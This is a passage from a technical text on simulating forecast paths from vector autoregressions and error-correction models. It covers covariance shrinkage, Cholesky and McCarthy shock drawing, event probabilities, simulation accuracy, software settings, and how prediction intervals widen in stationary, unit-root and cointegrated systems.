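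From the second step on, the covariances also affect the intervals for single series, because the lag coefficients carry each shock into the other series. The effect is small in the West German model, where the two-step standard deviation of investment growth is 4.87 points with the full matrix and 4.93 with the covariances set to zero.

### Many series and few observations

Σ has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 55 for ten series and 300 for 24. They all have to be estimated from the same sample that was already used to estimate the coefficients.

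Σ̂ is singular when K exceeds T − Kp − 1, which means that some weighted combination of the residuals is exactly zero at every date. The residuals in each equation are orthogonal in the sample to all Kp + 1 right-hand-side variables, so the rank of Σ̂ can't exceed T − Kp − 1. With 73 observations and two lags, the limit is 24 series. With 25, each equation has 51 coefficients, which leaves 22 degrees of freedom, so the 25 by 25 matrix Σ̂ has rank at most 22. Changing the divisor does not help, because it multiplies every entry by the same number.

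When Σ̂ is singular, the simulated one-step forecast of at least one linear combination of the variables has no uncertainty. Overfitting causes this, not any real predictability in the economy. The Cholesky factorization normally used to draw correlated shocks may also fail with an error.

The trouble starts well before that limit. Consider ten series with four lags and 81 observations, which leaves 40 degrees of freedom. Suppose the true shocks are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Every combination whose squared weights add up to 1 then also has variance 1. In Σ̂ the variances of such combinations range from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest, and random-matrix theory puts these at roughly

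(1 − √(10/40))² = 0.25 and (1 + √(10/40))² = 2.25

The simulated standard deviation of one combination would be about half the true one. An arbitrary combination is unlikely to be so far off, but a trader who searches the simulated paths for the lowest-risk hedge will tend to find the combinations whose risk Σ̂ understates most.

Fewer lags or fewer series reduce the problem. With two lags in place of four, the same ten series have 60 degrees of freedom and the range narrows to between 0.35 and 1.98. Another remedy is shrinkage, which takes a weighted average of Σ̂ and a simpler matrix:

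Σ̂(w) = (1 − w)Σ̂ + wD, with w between 0 and 1

A common choice for D is the diagonal of Σ̂ with zeros elsewhere. This leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by 1 − w. With w = 0.2, the West German correlation between income and consumption would fall from 0.55 to 0.44. In the ten-series example, D is close to the identity matrix, so the same w raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.25 to about 0.4 and lowers the largest from 2.25 to about 2. For any w above zero, the resulting matrix is non-singular if every series has some residual variance.

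Shrinkage adds some bias, because the simpler matrix is wrong. It also reduces sampling error, because that matrix has only K entries to estimate and their errors are modest. The best w is therefore larger when K is large relative to the degrees of freedom, and close to zero for a system like the West German one. A forecaster can estimate the w that minimises the expected squared error of the shrunk matrix's entries, or try several values and compare the resulting forecasts on past data.

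A diagonal D is a poor choice when the shocks are strongly correlated. In the wheat example, w = 0.2 lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.64. That raises the variance of the shock to the price gap from 0.4 to 0.72, which makes the standard deviation of the simulated gap a third too large. For such series, shrinking towards a matrix that keeps the estimated variances and gives every pair the average correlation works better. This target adds only one number to estimate and preserves most of the common movement.

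## Drawing the shocks and simulating the paths

A simulated path uses the same recursion as the point forecast but adds a random shock at every step. The shocks must have the covariance matrix Σ̂, but a random number generator normally supplies independent numbers with variance 1. Multiplying these by a suitable matrix gives them the right covariance.

### The algorithm

1. Factor the covariance matrix as Σ̂ = LL′, where L is lower triangular, meaning that every entry above its diagonal is zero. This is the Cholesky factorization.
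2. Take the last p observed values of all the series as the starting point.
3. Draw K independent standard normal numbers and stack them in a vector z.
4. Compute the shock u = Lz.
5. Compute the one-step forecast from the current values and add u. The result is the simulated value for that date.
6. Treat the simulated value as the latest observation and return to step 3 for a new z, until the path reaches the last horizon.
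7. Return to step 2 and start the next path.

Step 4 works because the covariance matrix of z is the identity matrix I, so that of Lz is LIL′ = Σ̂. For two series, the entries of L are

l₁₁ = √σ₁₁, l₂₁ = σ₁₂/l₁₁ and l₂₂ = √(σ₂₂ − l₂₁²)

where σ₁₁ and σ₂₂ are the variances of the shocks and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The first shock depends only on z₁. The second depends on both z₁ and z₂, and the part they share makes them correlated.

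Simulating 2,000 paths of three series over eight quarters produces an array of 48,000 numbers. The 5% quantile of one series at one horizon is roughly the 100th smallest of its 2,000 simulated values. The paths are worth saving as well as the quantiles, because separate quantiles for each date can't give the probability of an event that involves several dates.

A VECM goes through the same seven steps after conversion to a VAR in levels.

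### A path worked by hand

Suppose y₁ is the quarterly growth of a firm's sales, in percent, and y₂ is the growth of its workforce. The fitted model is a VAR(1) without constants:

y₁(t) = 0.5y₁(t−1) + 0.1y₂(t−1) + u₁(t)

y₂(t) = 0.4y₁(t−1) + 0.5y₂(t−1) + u₂(t)

The shocks have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.2. The formulas for L give l₁₁ = 2, l₂₁ = 0.6 and l₂₂ = 0.8, so u₁ = 2z₁ and u₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. In the last observed quarter, sales grew by 2% and the workforce by 1%. Each pair of numbers in the table lists sales first and the workforce second.

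| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal draws, z | 0.5, −1 | −1, 0.5 |
| Shocks, u = Lz | 1.0, −0.5 | −2.0, −0.2 |
| One-step forecast from the previous values on the path | 1.1, 1.3 | 1.13, 1.24 |
| Simulated path | 2.1, 0.8 | −0.87, 1.04 |
| Point forecast, for comparison | 1.1, 1.3 | 0.68, 1.09 |

At step 2, the one-step forecast for sales starts from the simulated values 2.1 and 0.8 and is 0.5(2.1) + 0.1(0.8) = 1.13. The point forecast for the same quarter starts from the step 1 point forecasts, 1.1 and 1.3, and is 0.68.

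A common mistake is to compute the whole point forecast first and then add fresh noise to each date. With the same draws, this would give −1.32 and 0.89 at step 2, which are too low by 0.45 and 0.15 because they omit the effect of the first quarter's shocks on the second quarter.

Paths made this way have the one-step spread at every horizon. The simulated standard deviation of workforce growth would always be 1, although the correct value is 1.54 at step 2 and about 2.1 after ten steps. The mistake also removes the correlation between quarters. The correct chance that sales fall in both of the next two quarters is 18%, but the faulty paths would give 11%. A quick look at the results may not reveal the problem, because the first quarter's interval is right and so is the average path at every date, but comparing the results with the normal formula at a later horizon will reveal it.

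Listing the workforce first would change L. The shocks would then be u₂ = z₁ and u₁ = 1.2z₁ + 1.6z₂, with the same variances and covariance as before. The order of the series therefore does not affect the predictive distribution, but it matters in studies of economic causes, where it often represents an assumption about which series reacts first.

Some functions, including MATLAB's *chol*, return the upper triangular factor, L′, by default. Using it in place of L would give the workforce shock a variance of 0.64 instead of 1. The code in MathWorks' *VAR Model Forecasting, Simulation, and Analysis* therefore specifies the lower factor.

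### McCarthy's method

The Cholesky factorization can fail when Σ̂ is singular. A method from 1972 avoids factoring the matrix at all. Evans, Klein and colleagues (1972), in *Short-Run Prediction and Long-Run Simulation of the Wharton Model*, ran random simulations of a US model with 47 random equations, which they had estimated on 17 years of quarterly data. In an appendix, Michael McCarthy proposed making each new shock from all the residuals:

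u = (1/√T) [r(1)û(1) + r(2)û(2) + … + r(T)û(T)]

The weights r(1) to r(T) are independent standard normal numbers, and each future date on each path gets a new set. Suppose there are three residual vectors, (2, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2. The weighted sum is (1.8, 0.3), and dividing by √3 gives the shock (1.04, 0.17).

Each weight multiplies the residuals of all the series at one date, which preserves their correlations. Because the weights for different dates are independent, the terms that multiply residuals from different dates have mean zero. Given the residuals, the covariance matrix of u is then (1/T) Σₜ û(t)û(t)′, which is Σ̃, the matrix without the correction for the number of coefficients. Dividing the weighted sum by √(T − Kp − 1) instead of √T makes the covariance matrix Σ̂.

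The shocks are exactly normal even if the residuals are not, because a sum of normal random numbers with fixed multipliers is normal. Shocks resampled directly from the residuals, by contrast, keep any heavy tails. McCarthy's method uses T random numbers per shock, while the Cholesky method uses K, but the extra draws take little time on a modern computer.

McCarthy pointed out that the method works however few observations there are. If the covariance matrix is singular, the simulation runs without an error message, but the simulated shocks have the same singular covariance matrix, so shrinkage is still necessary.

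McCarthy also gave a version for autocorrelated shocks, in which each date uses the previous date's list of weights shifted by one place. In one simulation of US output over 100 quarters, Evans and colleagues found cycles of about ten quarters with independent shocks and nearly sixteen with autocorrelated ones. If a VAR's residuals are autocorrelated, adding lags is usually better than simulating autocorrelated shocks, because it also improves the point forecast.

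### Questions that need simulated paths

Simulated paths are useful when a question combines several dates or series, or involves a nonlinear calculation. For a single series at a single date, the formula for the normal distribution is enough.

In *Estimating Event Probabilities from Macroeconometric Models Using Stochastic Simulation*, Fair (1993) estimated the probabilities of three events by counting the simulated paths in which each event occurred. The model of the US economy had 30 random equations. Fair simulated 1,000 paths over the five quarters from the start of 1990, using the actual values of variables determined outside the model. When only the shocks varied, the results were as follows.

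| Event within the five quarters | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least two consecutive quarters of falling output | 27.5% |
| At least two quarters of falling output, consecutive or not | 42.6% |
| At least two quarters with inflation above 7% | 0.2% |

The point forecast had output falling in only one of the five quarters, by 0.2% at an annual rate. It therefore contained no recession, although more than a quarter of the paths did. Output actually fell in the last two quarters. The first two probabilities also show how much the definition of an event matters, because dropping "consecutive" adds 15 percentage points.

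Events can also involve several series. Garratt, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *Forecast Uncertainties in Macroeconomic Modeling*, estimated the probabilities that the United Kingdom would meet its inflation target and that it would avoid a recession, separately and jointly. With saved paths, the forecaster can estimate the joint probability by counting the paths in which both events happen. Multiplying the separate probabilities would work only if the events were independent.

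The highest value along a path is not normally distributed, even though every value on the path is. For a random walk without drift, the chance of reaching a level above the starting point at some time up to the horizon can be up to twice the chance of being at or above that level at the horizon. A bank that must hold enough capital at every date needs the first probability.

A sum over several periods is normally distributed, but calculating its variance requires the covariances between forecast errors at different horizons, which standard software output often omits. For the firm's sales, the standard deviations of the growth forecasts are 2.00 at step 1 and 2.26 at step 2, and the errors have a correlation of 0.47. The standard deviation of total growth over the two quarters is therefore 3.66. Ignoring the correlation would give 3.02 and make the interval 17% too narrow. Adding the lower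 ends of the two quarterly intervals together, and likewise the upper ends, would make it 17% too wide. Adding up growth along each simulated path and taking quantiles of the totals avoids both errors.

Simulated paths can also be inputs to another model. Suppose a power plant costs 50 euros per megawatt-hour to run and operates only when the electricity price is higher than that. If the price forecast is 50 euros with a standard deviation of 10, the profit calculated from the point forecast is zero. The average profit over the simulated prices is about 4 euros per megawatt-hour, because the plant earns money when the price is high and shuts down when it is low.

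A forecaster may also want to simulate paths with some future values fixed. If the firm knows that its workforce will grow by 2.3% next quarter, one point above the forecast, the workforce shock is 1. The sales shock then has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, down from 2. According to MathWorks, MATLAB's *simulate* function works through the dates one at a time, calculating the shocks that the fixed values imply and drawing the missing ones from their conditional normal distribution. When a scenario fixes values at several dates, the earlier shocks are drawn without using the later values, so the paths only approximate the full conditional distribution.

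### From logs back to levels

Many VARs use logarithms, but forecast users want values in euros or megawatts, so the forecaster exponentiates every simulated value. If the model is in changes of logs, the forecaster first adds up the changes along each path, starting from the last observed log, and then exponentiates.

The mean and the median of the result differ. If the log of a series has a normal predictive distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the level has

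median = exp(m), mean = exp(m + s²/2)

For example, if exp(m) is 100 and s is 0.3, the median is 100, the mean is 104.6 and the 90% interval runs from 61 to 164. The mean is higher than the median because the distribution extends further above the median than below it. With s = 0.1 the mean is only 0.5% above the median, so the difference matters mainly for volatile series or long horizons.

When a variable is modeled in logs, exponentiating its point forecast gives the median of the level. Averaging the simulated logs and then exponentiating gives the same median, apart from simulation error. Averaging the exponentiated paths gives the mean. The mean is usually the right choice for a budget, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means, which is not generally true of medians. The median is better if the forecast should be as likely to be too high as too low.

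For a single date and a model in log levels, exponentiating the ends of a formula interval gives valid bounds for the level. The exponential function is increasing, so if 5% of the simulated logs lie below some value, 5% of the levels lie below its exponential. MathWorks's warning that transforming the ends does not give valid bounds is therefore too strong for this case. It does apply to a model in growth rates, where getting back to levels means adding up several quarters of growth, and the ends of the quarterly intervals do not add up to the ends of the interval for the level. MathWorks notes that quantiles of transformed paths are valid.

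### How many paths are enough

Another run with different random numbers gives slightly different quantiles. Suppose the forecaster estimates the quantile with probability q from N paths. The share of paths that fall below the true quantile has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N). Dividing by the height of the density at that point converts this into an error in the quantile itself:

standard error = √(q(1 − q)/N) / f

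For the 5% quantile of a standard normal distribution, f is 0.103 and the standard error is 2.11/√N. For the 1% quantile, f is 0.027, because few paths fall that far into the tail, and the standard error is 3.73/√N.

| Paths | Error of the 5% quantile, in standard deviations | Error of the 1% quantile, in standard deviations | Error of a 10% event probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
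| 200 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

The West German investment forecast for early 1979 has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The lower end of its 90% interval would have a standard error of 0.7 points with 200 paths and 0.1 points with 10,000. Two thousand paths are enough for a chart, and 10,000 are a sensible default when the numbers go into a table. Small VARs run quickly, so there is little reason to use fewer.

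Rare events need more paths. Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000. Fair's figure of 0.2% for high inflation came from two paths out of 1,000, so it shows that the event was unlikely under the model but not whether the chance was 0.1% or 0.4%. Akram, Binning and Maih (2016), in *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, used 200,000 paths for the US economy to estimate the chance that interest rates would stay below 1% for a year while growth stayed between 0% and 2%. This happened in 1,809 paths, or 0.9%, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. A thousand paths would have given about nine such cases, give or take three.

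With 100 paths, even the estimated probability of a common event is imprecise. In a version of the simulation that also varied the coefficients, Fair estimated the probability of a recession at 35.0% from 100 paths and 32.1% from 1,000. The standard error of the first figure is almost five points, so simulation error alone could explain the gap. Using the same random draws when comparing two versions of a model, as Fair did for the three main simulations, removes most of the simulation error from the difference between their results.

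Simulating more paths reduces the simulation error but not the error in the estimated model. With 73 observations, the estimated standard deviation of a shock has a relative error of about 8%, which moves the 5% quantile by 0.14 standard deviations. This error is as large as the simulation error from about 240 paths, and it stays the same with a million paths. Past a few thousand paths, extra digits in the quantiles describe the fitted model more precisely but give no more information about the future.

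### Bands for single dates and for whole paths

Charts of simulated forecasts usually connect the quantiles for each date to form a band. Even if the model is right, a 90% band of this kind has less than a 90% chance of containing the outcome at every date. For the firm's sales, the chance is 82% over two quarters. Independent errors would give 81%, so the correlation of 0.47 between the two quarters' errors raises it only slightly.

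Akram and colleagues illustrate the difference with forecasts of five US series over 20 quarters. They picked a simulated path that was among the most central tenth when judged as a whole, but on the ordinary chart it crossed all the bands and was sometimes outside the 68% one. On average, a series will be outside a correct 68% band in about six of 20 quarters, so a few quarters outside it are not evidence against the forecast.

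Simulated paths also let forecasters construct a band for the whole path. Akram and colleagues use the following method, which they take from earlier work by Dag Kolsrud.

1. At each date, and for each series of interest, compute the mean and standard deviation across the paths.
2. For each path, measure how many standard deviations it is from the mean at every date and for every series, and keep the largest of these distances.
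3. Rank the paths by this largest distance and keep the 90% with the smallest.
4. At each date, draw the band from the lowest to the highest value among the paths kept.

The band is constructed so that at least 90% of the simulated paths stay inside it throughout, which makes it wider than the ordinary band. For one series with independent errors over eight quarters, it extends about 2.48 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.645 for the ordinary band. Correlated errors make the band narrower, while including more series makes it wider. Akram and colleagues found their whole-path bands much wider than the ordinary ones.

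Whether to use the ordinary interval for each period or a band that covers the whole path depends on the question. Someone who has to make a payment in the fourth quarter needs the interval for that quarter. A grid operator who must meet demand in every hour of a winter has more use for the band, or can count the simulated paths in which demand exceeds capacity at some point.

The lower edge of an ordinary band is also a poor pessimistic scenario. At each point in time, the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below the lower edge of a 90% band, but in the sales example the chance of it staying below the edge for two consecutive quarters is only 1.1%. A simulated path is a more realistic bad scenario, such as one whose total growth is near the 5% quantile of the totals.

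### Running the simulation in statsmodels and MATLAB

In statsmodels, the function *simulate_var* draws normal shocks and returns the simulated paths, and its argument *nsimulations* sets the number of paths. The function's defaults suit simulating artificial data better than forecasting, so a forecaster has to change several of them.

- **Starting values.** Without *initial_values*, the paths start from the model's constants and not from the latest data. A series with a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.9 on its own last value has a long-run mean of 5, but its paths would start at 0.5. The starting values should be the last p observations, with the oldest first.
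- **Number of steps.** The starting values count towards *steps* and appear at the beginning of the output. To forecast eight quarters with a VAR(2), one must ask for ten steps and discard the first two rows. Asking for eight gives only six forecasts, and a chart that treats the first row as the first forecast will put every value two quarters too late.
- **Trends and outside variables.** If the model contains either, the default *offset* repeats their contribution from the estimation sample, and the number of steps must equal the length of that sample. A forecast needs an *offset* with the future values. With 80 observations, two lags and a linear trend, the offset for eight quarters ahead has ten rows. The last eight contain the constant plus the trend coefficient times 81, 82 and so on up to 88. The starting values overwrite the first two.
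- **Random numbers.** Since version 0.15, the argument *rng* replaces *seed*. A whole number still works, but a future release will use it to start a different generator, so the same script may then give different paths. Passing a NumPy *Generator* object avoids this.

To simulate a VECM, the forecaster can rewrite it as a VAR in levels and correct the divisor of its covariance matrix. The forecaster can then pass the coefficients, constants and corrected matrix to the class *VARProcess*, which has the same simulation function.

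MATLAB has a *simulate* function for both models. MathWorks' *Forecast VAR Model Using Monte Carlo Simulation* fits a VAR(4) to two US series, based on real output and the real interest rate, and simulates 2,000 paths over 21 quarters. The code passes the last four observations to the function as *Y0*. Omitting *Y0* produces no error when the inputs are numeric arrays, but the paths then do not start from the latest data. The example plots the mean plus and minus one standard deviation, which is a 68% band for each date under normal shocks.

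MathWorks' *VEC Model Monte Carlo Forecasts* fits a VECM with cointegrating rank 2 to 41 annual observations of short-, medium- and long-term Canadian interest rates. It plots 95% intervals from 1,000 simulated ten-year paths, then plots the intervals from the normal formula. It also converts the VECM to a VAR(3) and confirms that the point forecasts are the same. Both checks are worth copying. With 1,000 paths, each end of a simulated 95% interval has a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations, so gaps of that size from the formula are expected. A gap that keeps growing with the horizon, however, points to a mistake in the code.

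## How the intervals widen with the horizon

A simulated path differs from the point forecast only because of the shocks added at each step. Working out how those shocks affect later steps gives the normal formula for the exact interval width at every horizon, which we can use to check the simulation. It also explains why the intervals for some series stop widening after a few steps while those for others widen forever.

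### The forecast error as a sum of future shocks

Suppose the data come from a VAR(2) and the forecaster has the true coefficients. One step ahead, the forecast error e(1) is the shock u(T+1). At step 2 the model carries that error forward through A₁ and a new shock arrives, so e(2) = A₁u(T+1) + u(T+2). At step 3 both earlier errors carry forward:

e(3) = A₁e(2) + A₂e(1) + u(T+3) = u(T+3) + A₁u(T+2) + (A₁² + A₂)u(T+1)

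The pattern continues, and at horizon h the error of any VAR(p) is

e(h) = u(T+h) + Φ₁u(T+h−1) + … + Φₕ₋₁u(T+1)

The K by K matrices Φᵢ are the moving-average matrices. The entry in row j and column k of Φᵢ is the effect of a one-unit shock to series k on series j, i steps later. Lütkepohl computes them with the recursion

Φᵢ = Φᵢ₋₁A₁ + Φᵢ₋₂A₂ + … + Φᵢ₋ₚAₚ

which starts from Φ₀ = I and treats any Φ with a negative index as zero. In a VAR(1), Φᵢ is simply the i-th power of A₁. For a VECM, the forecaster first converts the model to a VAR in levels.

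Shocks at different dates are independent, so the covariance matrix of the sum is the sum of the covariance matrices:

Σy(h) = Σ + Φ₁ΣΦ₁′ + … + Φₕ₋₁ΣΦₕ₋₁′

The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard deviations of the h-step errors. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the point forecast. SAS's *VARMAX Procedure* writes the forecast error of a stationary model as the same sum of shocks, and Lütkepohl shows that the formula also holds for models with unit roots.

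Σy(h) does not contain the constants or the observed values, so the width depends on the horizon, the coefficients and Σ, but not on the state of the economy at the forecast origin. A forecast made in a recession has the same width as one made in a quiet year because Σ is assumed constant.

Extending the horizon from h to h + 1 steps adds ΦₕΣΦₕ′ to the forecast error covariance matrix. This term is the covariance matrix of Φₕu, so the variance it adds to a series, or to a fixed combination such as a sum or a difference, can't be negative. With fixed coefficients, the error variance therefore never falls as the horizon grows. It stays the same if the shocks have no effect on the series or combination h steps later.

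*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) describes errors that rise with the forecast horizon as a well-known property of optimal forecasts. The rise need not be steady. In the paper's model of German GDP growth forecasts, the typical error rises steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks ahead but hardly changes below 10 weeks or above 80.

The spread of the simulated paths should not narrow as the horizon grows, which gives a quick test of simulation output. With 2,000 paths, a simulated standard deviation has a relative standard error of 1.6%, so a band that has levelled off will vary slightly from one horizon to the next. A band that narrows by much more than that suggests a mistake in the code. If the model is wrong, the spread of its actual forecast errors may still narrow.

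### Stationary systems

The firm's sales and workforce growth follow a VAR(1) in which A₁ has the rows (0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5). The shocks have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.2. For the workforce, the second step adds

0.4²(4) + 2(0.4)(0.5)(1.2) + 0.5²(1) = 0.64 + 0.48 + 0.25 = 1.37

to the one-step variance of 1, for a total of 2.37. Only 0.25 of the increase comes from the workforce's own shock. The rest involves sales, which are much more volatile and affect hiring a quarter later. The same calculation for sales adds 1.13 to a variance of 4.

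| Quarters ahead | Sales growth, standard deviation | Sales growth, 95% half-width | Workforce growth, standard deviation | Workforce growth, 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.92 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 4.44 | 1.54 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 4.69 | 1.99 | 3.89 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 4.75 | 2.12 | 4.16 |
| Limit | 2.43 | 4.75 | 2.13 | 4.18 |

The interval for sales growth widens by about a fifth over the full forecast horizon, while the interval for workforce growth more than doubles. The sales interval is twice as wide as the workforce interval one quarter ahead, but only about a fifth wider a year ahead.

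The limit is the unconditional covariance matrix, Σy, which describes how much the series vary around their long-run means when nothing about their recent past is available. For a VAR(1) it solves the equation

Σy = A₁ΣyA₁′ + Σ

and the part still missing after h steps is A₁ʰΣy(A₁ʰ)′. The eigenvalues of A₁ are 0.7 and 0.3. In the long run the larger one dominates, and because A₁ʰ appears twice, the missing part shrinks by a factor of 0.7² = 0.49 per quarter. For the workforce it is 3.54 after one quarter, then 2.17, 1.17 and 0.60. In a model with more lags, the largest eigenvalue of the companion matrix sets the speed in the same way.

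One quarter ahead, the latest data reduce the error variance below its limit by 32% for sales and 78% for the workforce. Four quarters ahead, the reductions are 3% and 13%. A distant forecast is therefore little more than the long-run mean plus or minus the usual variation. Lütkepohl notes that in all stationary VARs, the past contains no information about the distant future.

How fast the intervals widen depends heavily on how close the largest eigenvalue is to 1. For a single series x(t) = ρx(t−1) + u(t), where the shock u(t) has variance 1, the standard deviation of the forecast error is as follows.

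| ρ | 1 step ahead | 8 steps ahead | 40 steps ahead | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 3.18 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.73 | 5.27 | 7.09 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.83 | 6.32 | None |
| 1.02 | 1.00 | 3.04 | 9.79 | None |

With ρ = 0.7, the variance reaches 90% of its limit within four steps. With ρ = 0.95 it takes 23 steps, and with ρ = 0.99 it takes 115. Over eight quarters, a series with ρ = 0.99 has almost the same interval as a random walk, so the choice between a stationary model and one with unit roots matters most at long horizons. The last row is an explosive series, whose variance eventually grows exponentially.

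### Unit roots, and levels built from growth rates

For a random walk, every Φᵢ equals 1, so the error variance is hσ². The width of the interval grows in proportion to √h, which means it keeps increasing, but at a slowing rate. For example, a forecast four times as far ahead has an interval twice as wide.

Most series with a unit root also have short-run dynamics, which change the multiple. Suppose the changes in a series follow

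Δx(t) = 0.5Δx(t−1) + u(t)

Suppose each change in a series equals 0.5 times the previous change plus a shock with variance σ². A one-unit shock then raises the level by 1 at once, by 1.5 after one more step, by 1.75 after two, and by 2 in the long run. The forecast variance of the level is σ² at the first step and grows by close to 4σ² per step at long horizons. At those horizons, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × 2σ√h on each side of the forecast, twice as far as multiplying the one-step width by √h would suggest. If the coefficient were −0.5, part of each shock would reverse, the long-run effect would be two-thirds, and the interval would be narrower than this scaling suggests. The scaling is correct only for a pure random walk.

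Lütkepohl presents the Beveridge–Nelson decomposition, which splits a unit-root series into a random walk, a stationary part and a starting value. The random walk is the sum of the shocks, each multiplied by its long-run effect. Its variance grows with the horizon and eventually far exceeds that of the stationary part.

The same thing happens whenever a forecaster sums growth-rate forecasts to get a level. In the firm example, with growth measured as the change in the logarithm, a surprise in this quarter's growth also affects growth in later quarters, and all these effects remain in the level. The matrix that carries a shock into the levels i steps later is the sum I + A₁ + A₁² + … + A₁ⁱ. As i grows, it approaches (I − A₁)⁻¹, which has the rows (2.38, 0.48) and (1.90, 2.38). A one-point shock to sales growth eventually raises sales by 2.4% and the workforce by 1.9%.

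| Quarters ahead | Sales growth, 95% half-width | Level of sales, 95% half-width | Level of the workforce, 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 22.4 | 21.5 |

These figures are in log points, so at eight quarters the interval for sales runs from 20% below the central forecast to 25% above it. Multiplying the one-quarter half-width by √8 would give 11.1, only half the correct figure. Adding the variances of the eight growth forecasts as if their errors were independent would give 13.0, which is not much better.

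Charts of growth rates and levels from the same simulation can therefore give opposite impressions. In the growth chart, the band barely widens after a year, which may suggest that forecasting three years ahead is no harder than forecasting one year ahead. In the levels chart, the band keeps widening. Both charts are correct, and the one to use depends on whether the decision requires a forecast of growth in a particular quarter or of the future level of sales.

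### Cointegrated systems

In a cointegrated system, the intervals for the individual series widen without limit but those for the stable relations do not. A small VECM shows both. Let y₂ be the wholesale price of a fuel and y₁ its retail price less the normal margin, both observed weekly. The retail price closes half of the previous week's gap, while the wholesale price is a random walk:

Δy₁(t) = −0.5[y₁(t−1) − y₂(t−1)] + u₁(t)

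Δy₂(t) = u₂(t)

The two shocks are independent and each has variance 1. As a VAR(1), the system has a coefficient matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). An appendix to *Pooled Bewley Estimator of Long Run Relationships in Dynamic Heterogenous Panels* (2023) works out the matrices for systems of this kind. With an adjustment speed of 0.5 and a long-run coefficient of 1,

Φᵢ has the rows (0.5ⁱ, 1 − 0.5ⁱ) and (0, 1).

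A retail shock loses half its effect on the retail price every week. The retail price reflects half of a wholesale shock after one week, three-quarters after two, and eventually all of it. The wholesale shock stays in both prices permanently.

Putting these matrices into the variance formula and adding up the terms gives

variance of y₁ = h − 4(1 − 0.5ʰ) + (8/3)(1 − 0.25ʰ)

variance of y₂ = h

variance of y₁ − y₂ = (8/3)(1 − 0.25ʰ)

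| Weeks ahead | Variance, retail | Variance, wholesale | Variance, gap | 95% half-width, retail | 95% half-width, wholesale | 95% half-width, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.77 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 8.67 | 10.00 | 2.67 | 5.77 | 6.20 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 48.67 | 50.00 | 2.67 | 13.67 | 13.86 | 3.20 |

One week ahead, the gap between the two prices is harder to forecast than either price because it contains both shocks. By week 10 it is much easier to forecast than either, and at week 50 its interval is less than a quarter as wide as either price's. Combining the two prices' separate intervals as if their errors were independent would give a half-width of 19.5 for the gap at week 50, six times the correct figure.

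The retail price has a slightly lower variance than the wholesale price from week 2 on, even though it also has shocks of its own. This is because those shocks fade and the most recent wholesale shocks have not fully reached the retail price.

The faster the adjustment, the sooner the gap's interval stops widening. If the retail price closed only a tenth of the gap each week, the limiting variance would be 10.5 instead of 2.67, the half-width would be 6.4, and the variance would take 11 weeks to reach 90% of its limit. In an example from Lütkepohl, one series moves all the way to the other's previous value in a single step, so the interval for the gap has the same width at every horizon.

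Christoffersen and Diebold (1996), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, use a similar example, in which one series is a random walk and the other is the same random walk plus independent noise. The forecast error variance of each series grows with h, but the error variance of their difference equals the variance of the noise at all horizons. They also prove the general result, which they credit to Engle and Yoo, that the variances of the level errors grow like h and the variances of the cointegrating combinations of those errors stay finite. Viewed as a function of the horizon, the forecast errors have unit roots and are cointegrated, like the series themselves.

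The intervals for changes also level off. *Forecasting in Cointegration Systems* (Clements and Hendry, 1995) derives separate error variances for levels, changes and cointegrated combinations. In the fuel example, the one-week change in the retail price has an error variance of 1 at week 1, 1.5 at week 2 and 1.67 in the limit. At week 50, the same simulation gives interval half-widths of 13.7 for the retail price, 3.2 for its gap from the wholesale price and 2.5 for its one-week change.

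### The long-run matrix

In a stationary system, the matrices Φᵢ shrink to zero. In a VECM whose only unit roots are those of the common trends, they approach a fixed matrix C, which contains the permanent effects of the shocks. For the fuel prices, both rows of C are (0, 1), because a retail shock has no permanent effect and a wholesale shock permanently moves both prices one for one.

Once Φᵢ is close to C, every further step adds about CΣC′ to the error covariance matrix. Dividing by the number of steps therefore gives

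Σy(h)/h → CΣC′

For the fuel prices, every entry of CΣC′ is 1. At week 50, dividing by h gives variances of 0.97 and 1.00 and a covariance of 0.96. The approximation works well for the width of the price intervals at long horizons, but it is useless for the gap because it sets the gap's variance to zero.

C has an explicit formula, which appears in both Lütkepohl and *Cointegrated Matrix Autoregression Models* (2024):

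C = β⊥[α⊥′(I − Γ₁ − … − Γₚ₋₁)β⊥]⁻¹α⊥′

Here α⊥ is a K × (K − r) matrix whose columns are orthogonal to those of α, and β⊥ is defined the same way from β. From right to left in the formula, α⊥′ extracts the K − r combinations of shocks that error correction does not undo, the inverse adjusts them for the short-run dynamics, and β⊥ distributes them among the series.

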